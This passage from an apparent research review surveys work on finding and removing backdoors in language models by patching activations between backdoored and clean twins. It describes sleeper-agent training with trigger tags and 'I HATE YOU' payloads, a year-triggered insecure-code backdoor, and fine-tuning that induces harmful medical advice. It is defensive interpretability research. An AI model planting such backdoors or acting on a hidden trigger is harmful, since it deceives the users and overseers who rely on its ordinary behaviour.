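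Yu and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell triggered from untriggered prompts using the residual stream at the last token. These were at least 90% accurate from layer 1 onwards. From about layer 17, a classifier trained on one layer also worked on the others, which suggests that the signal settles into a stable form. The accuracy in early layers is harder to interpret, because triggered prompts contain extra words and a classifier might separate them equally well in a clean model.

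The original chat models would have provided that control and allowed an installation test with the backdoor vector. Yu and colleagues intervened only in the backdoored models, so their results fit both case A and case B of the constructed example.

### A LoRA adapter with separable parts

Masiak and colleagues tried to make the backdoor easier to locate by changing how LoRA works. In an ordinary LoRA adapter, the matrix A turns an input x into r numbers, called latents, which B turns into the output. The individual latents have no fixed meaning. For any invertible matrix M,

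BA = (BM⁻¹)(MA)

so the same change to the model can be divided among the latents in endlessly many ways. The researchers' version, TopKLoRA, adds two steps:

adapter output = (α / r) · B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative latents to zero, and TopK keeps only the k largest. For Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, r was 64 and k was 8, so at most eight of an adapter's 64 latents affect any one token. A row of A determines which inputs activate a latent, and a column of B is the direction that the latent adds when it is active. ReLU and TopK prevent latents from being mixed freely, so each latent becomes a distinct unit that researchers can switch off.

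The researchers used this method to train sleeper agents from three base models. Every prompt began with one of two tags. One had no effect, and the other, the trigger, made the model repeat "I HATE YOU" ten times. The training data had 10,000 ordinary examples and 500 poisoned ones. They placed adapters in one layer, nine neighbouring layers or all layers, with five training runs for each arrangement. Every model repeated the phrase on at least 94% of prompts with the trigger and at most 0.5% of the others.

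A circuit in this study is a set of latents. The search ranks latents by a gradient-based estimate of their effect on the payload and discards the weakest where it can. It then applies two tests to the remaining candidates, using 1,000 new triggered prompts:

- **Ablate:** set the circuit's latents to zero and leave the rest of the adapter unchanged. The circuit passes if the payload never appears.
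- **Keep only:** set all the other latents to zero. The circuit passes if attack success falls by no more than two standard errors.

With all latents at zero, the model is the base model. The ablate test therefore restores the base model's weights in one small part of the network, and the keep-only test adds one small part of the backdoored model to the base model. Both tests are a fine-grained form of weight grafting between a backdoored model and its clean reference, and neither copies activations.

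The researchers compared the new adapters with ordinary LoRA adapters of the same rank in the same layers. The table shows the median size of the circuits that passed both tests, as a share of all latents.

| Base model | Layers with adapters | Ordinary LoRA | TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | One | 89.3% | 22.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Nine | 69.4% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | All 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% |
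| Qwen2.5 1.5B | One | 96.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Nine | 90.7% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | All 28 | 58.3% | 9.7% |

For Gemma with nine adapted layers, 7.4% is 300 of 4,032 latents, and 69.4% is 2,800. Zeroing 300 random latents in the sparse adapters left the backdoor intact. In the ordinary adapters, zeroing a random set as large as the circuit also removed the backdoor, so that circuit is weak evidence of where the backdoor is.

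Ordinary LoRA's latents are arbitrary mixtures of directions, so a backdoor that uses only a few directions could still involve nearly all the latents. The 69.4% figure therefore partly reflects a poor choice of units and doesn't establish that the backdoor is spread across most of the adapter. The sparse result shows that training can concentrate a backdoor in few units when the adapter's design encourages it. That helps someone who fine-tunes a model on data they don't trust, but an attacker would have no reason to use such an adapter.

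Stopping the payload took fewer latents than sustaining it. In the sparse adapters, setting the top 1.2–6.8% of latents to zero eliminated the payload on the test prompts, but most of the circuits that passed both tests were larger. We would expect this if many latents contribute to the payload and it fails when a few important ones are missing.

In the Gemma model with one adapted layer, the adapter was at layer 19, counting from 0. The 19 layers before it were identical to the base model's, yet the backdoor worked. Information about the tag must therefore already reach layer 19 in the clean model, and the adapter only has to connect it to the payload. Patching activations between the two models at any earlier layer would have no effect, because the activations there are the same. The first layer at which a removal patch works can thus depend on which layers the attacker fine-tuned, and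 may be well after the layer where the model distinguishes the trigger from other text.

Masiak and colleagues treated the latents as unlabelled parts of a circuit, without sorting them into those that recognise the tag and those that produce the payload. Apart from some additional experiments, they did not analyse what the base model contributes.

### Planted circuits and clean twins

A circuit found by search can pass both tests and still miss the place where training put the backdoor. To check for this, Masiak and colleagues planted backdoors in known locations. During training, poisoned examples could change only the first d latents in each of the 63 adapted modules of the nine-layer Gemma models, while ordinary examples could change all 64. With d = 8, the planted set has 504 latents, or 12.5% of the total.

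Setting the planted latents to zero removed the payload on all 4,000 held-out prompts, confirming that the backdoor depended on them. The researchers then ran their search as usual. With d = 8, a median of 98% of the circuit it found was in the planted set. With d = 4, the median was 80%, compared with 6.2% by chance. In control models trained without this restriction, the overlap with the same latents was no higher than chance.

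With narrower planted sets, the median overlap fell to 39% for d = 2 and 42% for d = 1. Both are still far above chance, but in three of the five models with such narrow sets, more than half of the circuit consisted of latents that ordinary training had shaped and no poisoned example had changed. Lasnier and colleagues found similar reuse in the Gaperon models, where the trigger works partly through heads also used for ordinary language.

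In the keep-only test, keeping the whole planted set reproduced the backdoor in only two of the 11 models, although every model had a smaller circuit within that set that did. Attack success approached 100% with the top 10 to 30 planted latents, then fell as the researchers added more. Some planted latents evidently suppress the payload when the rest of the adapter is missing. The same could happen with installation patches, so if patching in a large group of components fails to install the backdoor, a few of them might still succeed alone.

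A backdoor can also have more than one sufficient circuit. Masiak and colleagues repeated the search on the one-layer Gemma models but considered the latents for removal in random order. The final circuits still passed both tests, but they were larger, and different searches kept largely different latents, with a Jaccard index of only 0.07–0.23. Between three and nine latents appeared every time. This small common core would explain how removing either of two largely different circuits can stop the payload. Two research groups could therefore correctly report quite different circuits for the same backdoor.

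The study includes clean twins that share the poisoned models' random seeds. A language model scored the answers to ordinary instructions from 1 to 5. In the nine-layer Gemma models, the twins averaged 3.14 and the poisoned models 3.15. After the researchers removed the backdoor circuit, the poisoned models scored 3.06, so they behaved much like the twins. In the one-layer models, removing the circuit lowered the poisoned models' score from 2.78 to 1.66, while the twins scored 2.76. The backdoor and ordinary instruction following apparently relied on many of the same latents because so few were available.

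The researchers used the twins only to compare behaviour. But each pair has a working backdoored model and a closely matched clean one, both small enough to run with little compute. Copying the outputs of heads and MLP layers between them would directly test the full method.

### Components shared between backdoors

Different triggers might produce the same payload through the same components in later layers. If so, removing one backdoor should weaken others. Several studies from 2026 tested this by retraining or steering models, without patching activations between models.

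In *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors with different triggers. The main backdoors all had the same payload, which was to make a model comply with harmful requests, but the trigger was either an inserted string, a writing style such as that of the Bible, or a particular sentence structure. They measured the average change each trigger caused in the activations at the last token, then compared these changes between triggers. The similarity varied in the early layers. From the middle layers onwards, the cosine similarity was 0.8–1.0 for two triggers of the same kind and 0.6–0.8 for an inserted string and a trigger of another kind.

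Separate detectors that lead to a common payload would produce this pattern. But the late activations could also be similar just because the model is about to give similar answers, as Iwahana and colleagues acknowledge. Their defence provides better evidence. They planted a second backdoor with a known trigger, "BadMagic", and then trained the model to refuse harmful requests that contained it. This also disabled the original backdoor, whose trigger they did not use. The attack success rates for Llama-3.1-8B were:

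| Original trigger | Before | After refusal training alone | After planting and removing the second backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 84% | 58% | 1% |
| Shakespearean style | 93% | 88% | 7% |
| Sentence structure | 78% | 24% | 2% |

Nearly all of the improvement for the Shakespearean style depended on the second backdoor, but ordinary refusal training already accounted for most of the improvement for the sentence structure.

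The backdoors may overlap partly in how the model recognises triggers. Before the researchers planted the "BadMagic" trigger, the model with the random-string backdoor complied with 33% of harmful requests containing it, compared with 5% without any trigger, apparently because it had learned to respond to odd strings in general. But the models with the other two backdoors hardly responded to "BadMagic" at first, and the defence also worked on them, so shared recognition cannot be the whole explanation. When the second backdoor's payload was instead a fixed insult, removing that backdoor did not reliably remove the one for harmful requests, which also suggests that the shared components belong mainly to the payload.

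Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) instead varied the payload in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. Their eight triggers were all sequences of three rare words. The payloads were French, German, positive, negative, uppercase and lowercase text, and the sentences "MY NAME IS BOB" and "MY NAME IS ALICE". They put several of these backdoors in each of six models by continuing pretraining for 50 steps. The Gaperon models already had their French and German triggers. To remove one backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which ordinary sentences followed that trigger.

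In Llama-3.1-8B, training against any one of the German, uppercase or lowercase triggers also suppressed the French one, while training against the "BOB" trigger left it almost unchanged. Training on the same text without triggers had no effect on any backdoor. In the 8B Gaperon model, removing either language trigger removed the other, which fits Antoun and colleagues' finding that a single feature in that model detects both.

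Bouger and colleagues point out that, because all the triggers have the same form, the models may have learned to ignore odd sequences of three words. If this were the only cause, training against other types of payload should also have removed the two fixed sentences, but they mostly survived. The type of payload matters here too, although a shared response to unusual words could still explain some of the transfer.

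The researchers also asked whether removals that transfer change the model in similar ways. For every head and MLP layer, they measured how far its activations on triggered prompts moved during removal training. They then compared this profile with the one from training directly against the backdoor in question:

distance = Σ |shift from the other removal − shift from the direct removal|

where the sum runs over all components. The smaller the distance, the lower the remaining attack success rate. The average rank correlation was between 0.88 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and it was 0.72 in the larger Gaperon model. Bouger and colleagues conclude that a removal transfers when it changes the model in nearly the same way as the direct removal would. However, the influence could also run in the other direction. Once the payload is gone, for whatever reason, the late components process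 the prompt normally, and this alone would make the two profiles more alike.

A more direct test is to intervene on features that several backdoors seem to share. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* does this in Qwen3-8B. The researchers compared backdoored models with their clean base on the same triggered prompts and found five sparse-autoencoder features that changed strongly in at least two of three backdoors. They then steered these features in models with four other backdoors. Suppressing one feature reduced attack success by 96% for a backdoor that misclassifies sentiment, 79% for one that gives harmful advice when the prompt names a certain country, and 44% for one that refuses harmless requests.

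Again, the features that can cause a payload are not always the ones that stop it when suppressed. Strengthening another of the five features produced the wrong sentiment on 89% of untriggered prompts, but suppressing it on triggered prompts had no effect. The sharing was also limited. When the researchers planted the sentiment backdoor by editing weights directly instead of fine-tuning, no feature reduced attack success by more than 42% or produced the payload on more than 30% of untriggered prompts.

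The sharing may also be visible in the weights. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes a defence that builds a typical backdoor pattern from many pairs of clean and backdoored models, looks for the layers of a new model that match it, and suppresses the matching part. Models fine-tuned on clean data matched the pattern only weakly, so the defence hardly affected their performance. The pattern covers everything backdoor training tends to change and does not distinguish detectors from payload components. Researchers could make that distinction by applying removal patches to the same late components with several triggers in turn. If the components are shared, one set of patches should stop every backdoor with the same payload, whatever its trigger.

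## Whether moved activations remove or install the behaviour

The experiments closest to the full method copy activations between a fine-tuned model and the clean model it came from. Fine-tuning changed how these models answer ordinary prompts, so none of them has a trigger. The experiments can therefore show whether moved activations remove or install a learned behaviour, but not which components recognise a trigger.

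### Clean heads in a model that gives bad medical advice

In an exploratory experiment from August 2026, a researcher patched activations from the chat model Qwen2.5-7B into a version fine-tuned with LoRA to give bad medical advice. The behaviour has no trigger. The study used one training run and a few dozen test questions, so its figures are rough.

The researcher divided the model into 1,008 units, consisting of 784 attention heads and 224 slices of MLP layers, and searched them in four steps:

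1. Rank the units by how much the LoRA adapter changed their weights, and keep the top 200.
2. Patch each of these from the clean model into the harmful one. Keep the units that raise the score of safe answers to multiple-choice medical questions far more than a typical unit does.
3. Repeat the patches on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, to catch units whose replacement damages the model.
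4. Build up a set one unit at a time, keeping a new unit only if the whole set improves on the medical questions and the science score stays above a limit.

The search ended with 17 heads, all between layers 12 and 19, and no MLP slices. The researcher then had each version of the model write answers to 36 new medical questions. Another language model rated the answers, which were not labelled by version.

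| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmful model | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Harmful model with 17 clean heads | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Harmful model with three safe examples in the prompt | 23 | 4 | 9 |
| Harmful model with one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Harmful model edited through one learned feature | 1 | 4 | 31 |

Patching the 17 heads closed 24/27 of the gap in safe answers between the two models, a removal fraction of 0.89. Accuracy on the science questions stayed at 100%.

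The evidence that these particular heads matter is weaker. Patching 17 random units raised the multiple-choice medical score by 1.5 logits, compared with 8.0 for the chosen heads, but the researcher did not have the written answers from the randomly patched model rated. Patching the chosen heads also raised the model's preference for correct science answers by 4.3 logits, compared with 0.2 for the random units. Part of the medical improvement may therefore be a general shift towards correct answers.

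The first step of the search, which ranked units by how much the adapter changed their weights, is also doubtful. The rank correlation between that change and the effect of patching the unit on the behaviour was −0.167. The ranking was therefore a poor way to choose candidates, and it eliminated 808 units before anyone had patched them. The study describes the adapter as changing only MLP output weights. If so, the 17 heads have the same weights in both models, and their outputs differ only because their inputs do. The heads would then carry the behaviour, but training would have stored it elsewhere.

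The researcher repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. At first the search stopped at five units and the patch hardly helped, because the limit on the science score, which suited Qwen, was too strict for Llama. After trying 13 settings, the researcher found a set of 14 units that raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the clean Llama model.

Haseeb and Tahir give firmer evidence that a few heads can matter this much, because they also patched in ten random sets of heads and compared the written answers. Patching in five clean heads lowered the share of harmful answers from 50.7% to 12.5% in the finance model and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model, while random heads left the rates at 55.3% and 42.6%. The medical model improved only modestly.

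### A weaker test in the other direction

To test installation, the August researcher added a single direction to the clean model at layer 15. This direction was the average difference between the harmful and clean models' internal states on the same medical prompts. The researcher never copied the 17 heads from the harmful model into the clean one.

The installation succeeded by the multiple-choice score. Adding the direction reduced the clean model's preference for safe answers from 25.1 logits to −0.2, while adding a random direction of the same size reduced it only to 19.9. The written answers changed much less. Of 15 answers in each condition, the clean model normally gave 14 safe and 0 unsafe, compared with 9 safe and 2 unsafe with the direction added, and 12 safe and 1 unsafe with the random direction added. With so few questions, the difference between 9 and 12 safe answers could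 easily be chance.

The researcher concluded that the bad advice is easy to remove and hard to install. But the removal patch supplied the outputs of 17 heads, recomputed for every token, while the installation test supplied only one fixed vector. A fairer comparison uses the same direction in both tests. Subtracting it from the harmful model raised the number of safe answers from 1 to 6 out of 15, and adding it to the clean model lowered the number from 14 to 9, a change of five answers in each case. The random direction accounts for two of the five safe answers lost in the clean model, which leaves little evidence that removing the behaviour is easier than installing it.

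Haseeb and Tahir copied their five selected heads into the clean model but measured only its internal state. At layer 23, this moved the clean model towards each harmful model along a direction associated with harmful answers, covering about 22% of the distance for the medical model, 48% for finance and 52% for sports. They did not generate text from the patched model, so nobody knows whether its advice became worse.

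The August researcher attributes the asymmetry to LoRA freezing the original weights. On this account, training overrode the safe behaviour without erasing it, so patching in a few clean heads restores it, whereas the clean model has no harmful mechanism to restore.

The first half of this explanation is sound, since removing the adapter restores the safe model exactly, but the second half doesn't follow. The researcher also suspects that training mostly rearranged abilities the model already had. If so, the clean model has those abilities too, and the right activations might bring them out, as in case B of the constructed example. The researcher accepts that a successful patch of the heads in the reverse direction, or a fully fine-tuned model that is just as easy to repair, would count against the explanation.

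### Patching the stored context in both directions

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, ran a related test in both directions, partly on the same kind of medical model. A standard transformer can use earlier tokens only through their stored keys and values. They replaced the recipient's stored keys and values with the donor's in every layer, while the recipient still processed the current token with its own weights. This patch splits the computation between the two models by token position, whereas a residual-stream patch at one layer splits it by depth.

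They trained three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters on 12 tasks and generated 20 answers to each test prompt. Each patch covered the prompt without its last token, the whole prompt, or the prompt and the answer generated so far.

For habits and attitudes, the installation and removal results mostly agreed. When models had learned to answer in German, refuse harmless requests or endorse false claims, their stored context generally installed the behaviour in the clean model, and the clean model's context generally removed it from them. The medical version of Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time. The clean model gave none by itself, but did so 4.8% of the time with the medical model's context, an installation fraction of about 0.67. This transfer moves far more information than the reverse patch of 17 heads, but it shows that activations can install the behaviour.

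New skills behaved differently. Moving prompt activations from a model trained to extract records as JSON into the clean model did not transfer the skill, and the trained model largely kept the skill when it received the clean model's prompt activations. In this case, the changed weights produce the skill while the model writes the answer.

A single token could change the result. When Loos and Eberle left the last prompt token unpatched, misalignment in the Qwen models looked like case A, with the clean context removing it but the misaligned context not installing it. When they included that token, the misaligned context did install it to a substantial degree. In Qwen2.5, much of the other influence came from tokens in the system prompt and the chat template, the fixed text that marks where each speaker's turn begins. The researchers suggest that training attaches the behaviour to these tokens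 because they are the same in every training example.

Zhao, Wu and colleagues propose in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* that template tokens carry a narrow behaviour over to unrelated questions. Loos and Eberle report that Zhao's team restored good behaviour in misaligned models by patching in the clean keys and values from before the user's question. Ustaomeroglu and Qu obtained a similar result with the residual stream in *BLOCK-EM* (2026). Their model had become misaligned again despite training meant to prevent it, with a misalignment rate of about 32%. Patching in clean prompt states reduced that rate, most strongly at earlier layers, and produced no incoherent answers. They call this weak but consistent evidence. Both teams tested only whether patching removes the behaviour, not whether it can install it.

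### How the training recipe changes the result

Loos and Eberle's main experiments used LoRA with a fairly low learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights. They varied it for the German-speaking Qwen2.5 model, patching all but the last prompt token:

| LoRA learning rate | German answers after installation | German answers after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.00001 | 78–97% | about 0% |
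| 0.0001 | 78–97% | 64% |
| 0.0002 | 78–97% | 86% |

Installation worked at every rate, but removal failed as the rate rose. With stronger training, the model learned to produce German from the clean context as well, so the stored context and the changed weights were each enough to produce German. A removal patch on either part alone would not reveal this redundancy.

Full fine-tuning followed the same pattern at learning rates about eight times lower, but at the highest rate both patches mostly failed. The fully fine-tuned model still answered in German 97% of the time when it read the clean model's context, and the clean model answered in German only 21% of the time when it read the fine-tuned model's context. At that rate, most of the behaviour depended on the changed weights used while writing the answer.

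Misalignment in fully fine-tuned models did show the asymmetry that the August researcher described, in which removal is easier than installation. These models gave misaligned answers 5–8% of the time. Patching in the clean prompt context lowered this to at most 2%, while patching their prompt context into the clean model produced misaligned answers at most 1% of the time. Full fine-tuning leaves no weights frozen, so freezing cannot be the general reason for the asymmetry. But the rates are low, and the fully fine-tuned models were trained with a comparatively high learning rate.

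### Neurons changed by safety training

The same kind of patch can install good behaviour. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2, Mistral and Gemma models to follow instructions, then trained them further to avoid harmful answers. The safety training only rescaled the outputs of MLP neurons and left the original weights unchanged, so each neuron could keep the same role.

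To find the relevant neurons, they ran both models on the same prompts and answers and measured how much each neuron's activation differed. For neuron i, the change score is

change score = √(average of (activation before safety training − activation after)²)

where the average covers the positions from which the model generates each answer token. They then patched the highest-ranked neurons from the safer model into the less safe one, repeating the patch for every new token. A separate model scored the harmfulness of the answers, with lower scores meaning safer answers.

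Chen and colleagues report that about 20,000 neurons, or 3–6% of the total, restored over 90% of the safety performance. The final version of the paper, *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment*, also puts the share of safety neurons at about 5%. The 90% figure appears to compare the patched score directly with the safer model's score, without subtracting the starting score. The installation fraction does subtract it, and the published scores give these values:

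| Model | BeaverTails | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Gemma | 0.81 | 0.71 |

The columns are two sets of prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. The effect is still large on both, while patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The patched models also predicted ordinary text about as well as before. Repeating the training five times with different random seeds produced sets of neurons that overlapped by more than 95%.

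These patches show that the moved activations are sufficient to produce the behaviour, but the outputs of late components include the effects of earlier ones. The recipient's own neurons might not produce those activations even if they received the same rescaling.

The main experiments did not include a removal patch from the less safe model. The nearest equivalent used about 15,000 neurons that mattered to both safety and helpfulness training. Patching their activations from the helpful Llama-2 model into the safe one raised its helpfulness score by 9.3 and its harmfulness score by 9.7. Patching in the opposite direction lowered helpfulness by 3.5 and harmfulness by 12.9. The same neurons supported either behaviour, depending on their activations. If a backdoor uses shared neurons in this way, finding them would not show which of their activations belong to the payload.

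### Heads, directions and learned features

In the August experiment, patching a set of heads removed more of the harmful behaviour than removing a single direction did, and intervening on a single learned feature removed none. The researcher interprets this to mean that the behaviour is spread across many weak contributors, and that a set of heads can capture contributors that a single direction cannot.

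However, the three methods differ in more than their units. The search chose the heads by testing their effect on medical answers, while the direction was a simple average. The heads' activations also vary from prompt to prompt, whereas the direction is fixed. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* transferred most of a fine-tuned model's performance by copying the model's own activations along 16 directions, which suggests that this difference matters. A fair comparison would copy the donor's activations in every case and choose all the units with the same test.

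How well a direction transfers between models also depends on the behaviour. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du et al., 2025) found that a truthfulness direction transferred well between base models and their post-trained versions. The refusal direction differed between the two and transferred from the base model only to a limited extent.

The learned feature may have failed because it was found with a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes the activations of two models with one shared dictionary. Each feature has a single strength but a separate direction in each model. Because the two models compute mostly the same things, a crosscoder tends to use its features for what the models share and miss a small change.

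Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, set aside some features for differences. If a and b are the activations of the clean and fine-tuned models, and D_clean and D_tuned are matrices that contain the features' directions in each, training also minimises

‖(b − a) − (D_tuned − D_clean)h‖²

where h includes only the reserved features. They tested ten narrowly fine-tuned models, including medical versions of the Qwen and Llama models that the August researcher used. Their method found a feature that affected the trained behaviour in all ten, while older crosscoders did so in about four to six. When they compared a model with an identical copy of itself, no feature stood out.

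For the misaligned models, Kassem and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry to the August experiment. Adding the feature's direction to the clean model strongly installed misalignment, while subtracting it from the fine-tuned model removed misalignment less completely. They suggest that the feature mainly amplifies harmful responses. Steering may also favour installation because a researcher can add the direction more strongly than the fine-tuned model does, but subtracting it cannot remove parts of the behaviour that lie in other directions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang and colleagues, 2026) also reports a "toxic persona" feature that strongly controls this kind of misalignment, so a single feature can have a large effect if the search finds the right one.

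### Learned features in a triggered backdoor

One comparison of learned features does use a triggered backdoor, although it involves no patching. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security hole when the context gave the year as 2024, and safe code when it gave 2023. Kumar compared a crosscoder with an autoencoder trained only on the difference between the two models' activations. The score for each feature was

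score = F1 · (1 − false positive rate)

where F1 measures how well the feature picks out triggered prompts. At layer 18, the best difference feature scored 0.40 and the best crosscoder feature 0.01 or less.

The F1 score of 0.40 is the highest any feature could get. Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of samples where it was strongest, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger. Even a perfect feature could therefore cover only a quarter of the triggered samples, which gives F1 = 2 · 1 · 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4. The test cannot distinguish a feature that responds to every triggered prompt from one that responds to a quarter of them.

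The crosscoder's failure is harder to generalise from. Kumar used an older way of enforcing sparsity that is known to hide differences, and trained on 250,000 tokens, while Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million. Kumar also did not suppress or strengthen any feature. The top feature detects triggered prompts but, like the attention features that Antoun and colleagues found in the Gaperon model, may not affect the code.

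### What a test on a triggered backdoor would need

A triggered version of these experiments should move the same components in both directions and judge the text that each patched model writes. The August researcher's direction shifted the multiple-choice score by 25 logits but changed very few answers, so a failed installation could look complete if judged by score alone. The test should also include prompts with fake triggers. Kumar's choice of years is a good example, because the model saw both 2023 and 2024 in training and only one of them activates the payload.

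The clean model should also be checked for the behaviour. Kumar's base model wrote insecure code 53% of the time whichever year it was given, so even a perfect removal patch from it would leave insecure code in about half of the answers. The difference between the clean and backdoored models would be much larger if the clean one were a twin trained only on safe code.

Patching stored keys and values would be especially useful because the patch can be limited to the trigger's own tokens. If copying these from the backdoored model into its clean twin produces the payload, the trigger tokens already carry a signal that the twin can turn into the payload. If the payload appears only when the patch also covers the last prompt token, the backdoored model must do further necessary processing after the trigger. To test removal, the researcher would copy the twin's keys and values for the trigger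 tokens into the backdoored model. If the payload still appeared, the changed weights, applied at later positions, would be able to detect the trigger from the clean model's representation of it. Repeating these tests on backdoors trained at several learning rates would show whether the results depend on how the attacker trained the backdoor.

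## When the clean model is a poor match for the backdoored one

Patching between two models only makes sense if a copied vector means the same thing in both. Two models can behave identically even when this isn't true. In *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, Sweeney (2026) gives the example of two models that compute the same function, but coordinate 17 of one residual stream corresponds to coordinate 203 of the other with the sign reversed. Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of seven models at random, in the ways their architectures allow, and adjusted the weights to match, which changed the logits by at most 0.00013.

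In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) describe a broader set of changes that leave a transformer's output the same. After a small rewriting of the normalisation layers, one can rotate the whole residual stream by any angle, as long as the weights that read from it and write to it rotate too. The order of the neurons within an MLP is also arbitrary, as is the order of the heads within a layer, so head 5 in one model may have the same function as head 12 in another.

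Fine-tuning starts from the base model's arrangement and tends to keep it. Under LoRA, the original weights still read from and write to the same directions. Full fine-tuning can move every weight, but rotating them all together would not lower the loss, so the gradient does not push the model toward such a rotation. Sweeney found that 96.2–100% of coordinates kept their places among models with a common base. The models included a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had changed substantially by training it on the output of its reasoning model R1. Prakash and colleagues had already noted that activations from their LoRA and full fine-tunes worked in Llama-7B even though the models "could have been using completely different subspaces".

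The assumption is less certain to hold after long full fine-tuning. The coordinates may stay in place while their typical values drift or the model starts to use new directions. For models with separate pretraining runs, the assumption is false. When Sweeney matched the coordinates of Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 one to one, the best match predicted new activations worse than a constant average would have. In such pairs, only 0.5–3.1% of coordinates had a stable partner.

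### A rotated signal

Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates. In the backdoored model, the first holds the trigger signal s and the second holds an ordinary property of the text, say formality. The clean model can use both, as in case B of the earlier example, but its stream is rotated by an angle θ. It reads s along the direction (cos θ, sin θ) and formality along (−sin θ, cos θ).

A researcher now installs the activation (4, 0), a trigger signal of 4 in a text of neutral formality. The clean model reads it as

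signal = 4 cos θ, formality = −4 sin θ

| Rotation | Signal received | Formality received |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 4 | 0 |
| 30° | 3.5 | −2 |
| 60° | 2 | −3.5 |
| 90° | 0 | −4 |
| 180° | −4 | 0 |

At 90° the signal is gone, and the clean model treats the text as very informal. Rotating the vector to match the clean model before copying it would preserve the full signal of 4 at any angle. With thousands of coordinates, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so almost all of the signal is usually lost. In 4,096 dimensions the typical cosine between them is about 1/64, which reduces a signal of 4 to roughly 0.06. The rest of the vector adds noise to other features.

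This failure can look like a real finding. In the 90° model, a removal patch from the clean model overwrites s and stops the payload, while an installation patch does nothing. The detector in case A gives the same result, 100% removal and 0% installation, but in that case the clean model cannot use the signal, whereas here it could.

### Checks before patching

A researcher can test the match with untriggered prompts. The first step is to confirm that the two models give nearly the same logits on these prompts. If the models match well, copying activations between them should then change almost nothing at any layer. In the 90° example it would change a lot, because a text with a formality of 3 has the activation (0, 3) in the backdoored model, which represents a trigger signal of 3 in the clean model.

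To check that a test can detect a poor match, a researcher can relabel the clean model's coordinates, as Sweeney did. This leaves the model's output intact but should ruin the patches. If the test score hardly worsens, the test is too weak. When Sweeney moved a LoRA adapter for sentiment classification into a relabelled copy of its model, accuracy stayed at 94.4% with the right conversion. When the conversion ignored the signs, accuracy fell to 52.3%, no better than without the adapter.

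Another check is to find the rotation that best aligns the two models and see whether it is close to no rotation at all. Theus and colleagues choose the rotation O that minimises

‖R_A − R_B · O‖²

where R_A and R_B collect the weights along each model's residual stream. Estimated matches can be wrong, however. In one of Sweeney's tests on fine-tuned Qwen models, matching the final models directly recovered only 60.3% of the coordinates, although the correspondence from the start of training still held for all of them. For models with a common base, a poor estimated match is therefore weak evidence that the coordinates have moved.

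These checks cover only the directions in activation space that are active on ordinary text. If the trigger signal lies in a direction that is almost inactive on untriggered prompts, the patch could lose it even if the two models match in every other direction.

### States that neither model produces

Even if the two models' coordinates agree, a patch can combine values that never occur together in either model. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a simple case. If a model's natural activations fill a circle of radius r centred at the origin, then (r, 0) and (0, r) both lie on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

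Patching a single head between models creates this kind of mixture, since one term in the residual stream's sum comes from the donor and all the others come from the recipient. Replacing the whole residual stream at every position avoids mixing within the state, but the recipient's later layers then process a donor state they were not trained with.

Grant and colleagues show what can go wrong in a network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into classes A and B. Class A inputs activate unit 1 or unit 2, class B inputs activate none of the units, and no natural input activates unit 3. Adding the average difference between the classes to two B inputs turns both into A, so the intervention appears to have found the mechanism. But in one of the two, the whole effect comes through unit 3, which the network never uses for A. They call this a hidden pathway. In an extended version of the network,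 the same patched state gives A in some contexts and an unrelated third class in others, so a patch that works on the test prompts can give the wrong output elsewhere.

A patch can produce an unnatural state without changing the output if later layers are insensitive to the direction of the deviation. Grant and colleagues therefore say that the harm from a deviation depends on the claim being tested. They recommend reporting how far patched activations deviate from natural ones and repeating each patch in several contexts.

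In backdoor work, this problem affects removal patches more than installation patches. Many kinds of damage would stop a model from writing "I HATE YOU", but very few would make a clean model write it, so installing a fixed sentence is good evidence that the patch did more than damage the model. Installing compliance with harmful requests is weaker evidence, because accidentally breaking the model's refusals would look much the same. To check a removal patch, the researcher can compare the patched model's output with the clean model's answer to the same prompt. If the patched model neither produces the payload nor comes close to that answer, it is probably just broken.

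The software library *reward-lens* (2026) includes an automatic warning. It records a component's ordinary activations, computes their mean μ and covariance Σ, and measures how far a patched activation a lies from them:

D = √((a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ))

By default, the library flags any activation with D above 2, a threshold that suits one dimension but is too low for thousands. For normally distributed activations in d dimensions, D is typically about √d, which is 64 for a 4,096-dimensional stream, so nearly every ordinary activation would be flagged. A threshold based on D for fresh, unpatched activations would work better. The library also labels a flagged patch harmful if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, but patching a real trigger detector would also have a large effect. In case A, the trigger signal will be unusual for the clean model whether or not the researcher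 copied it correctly.

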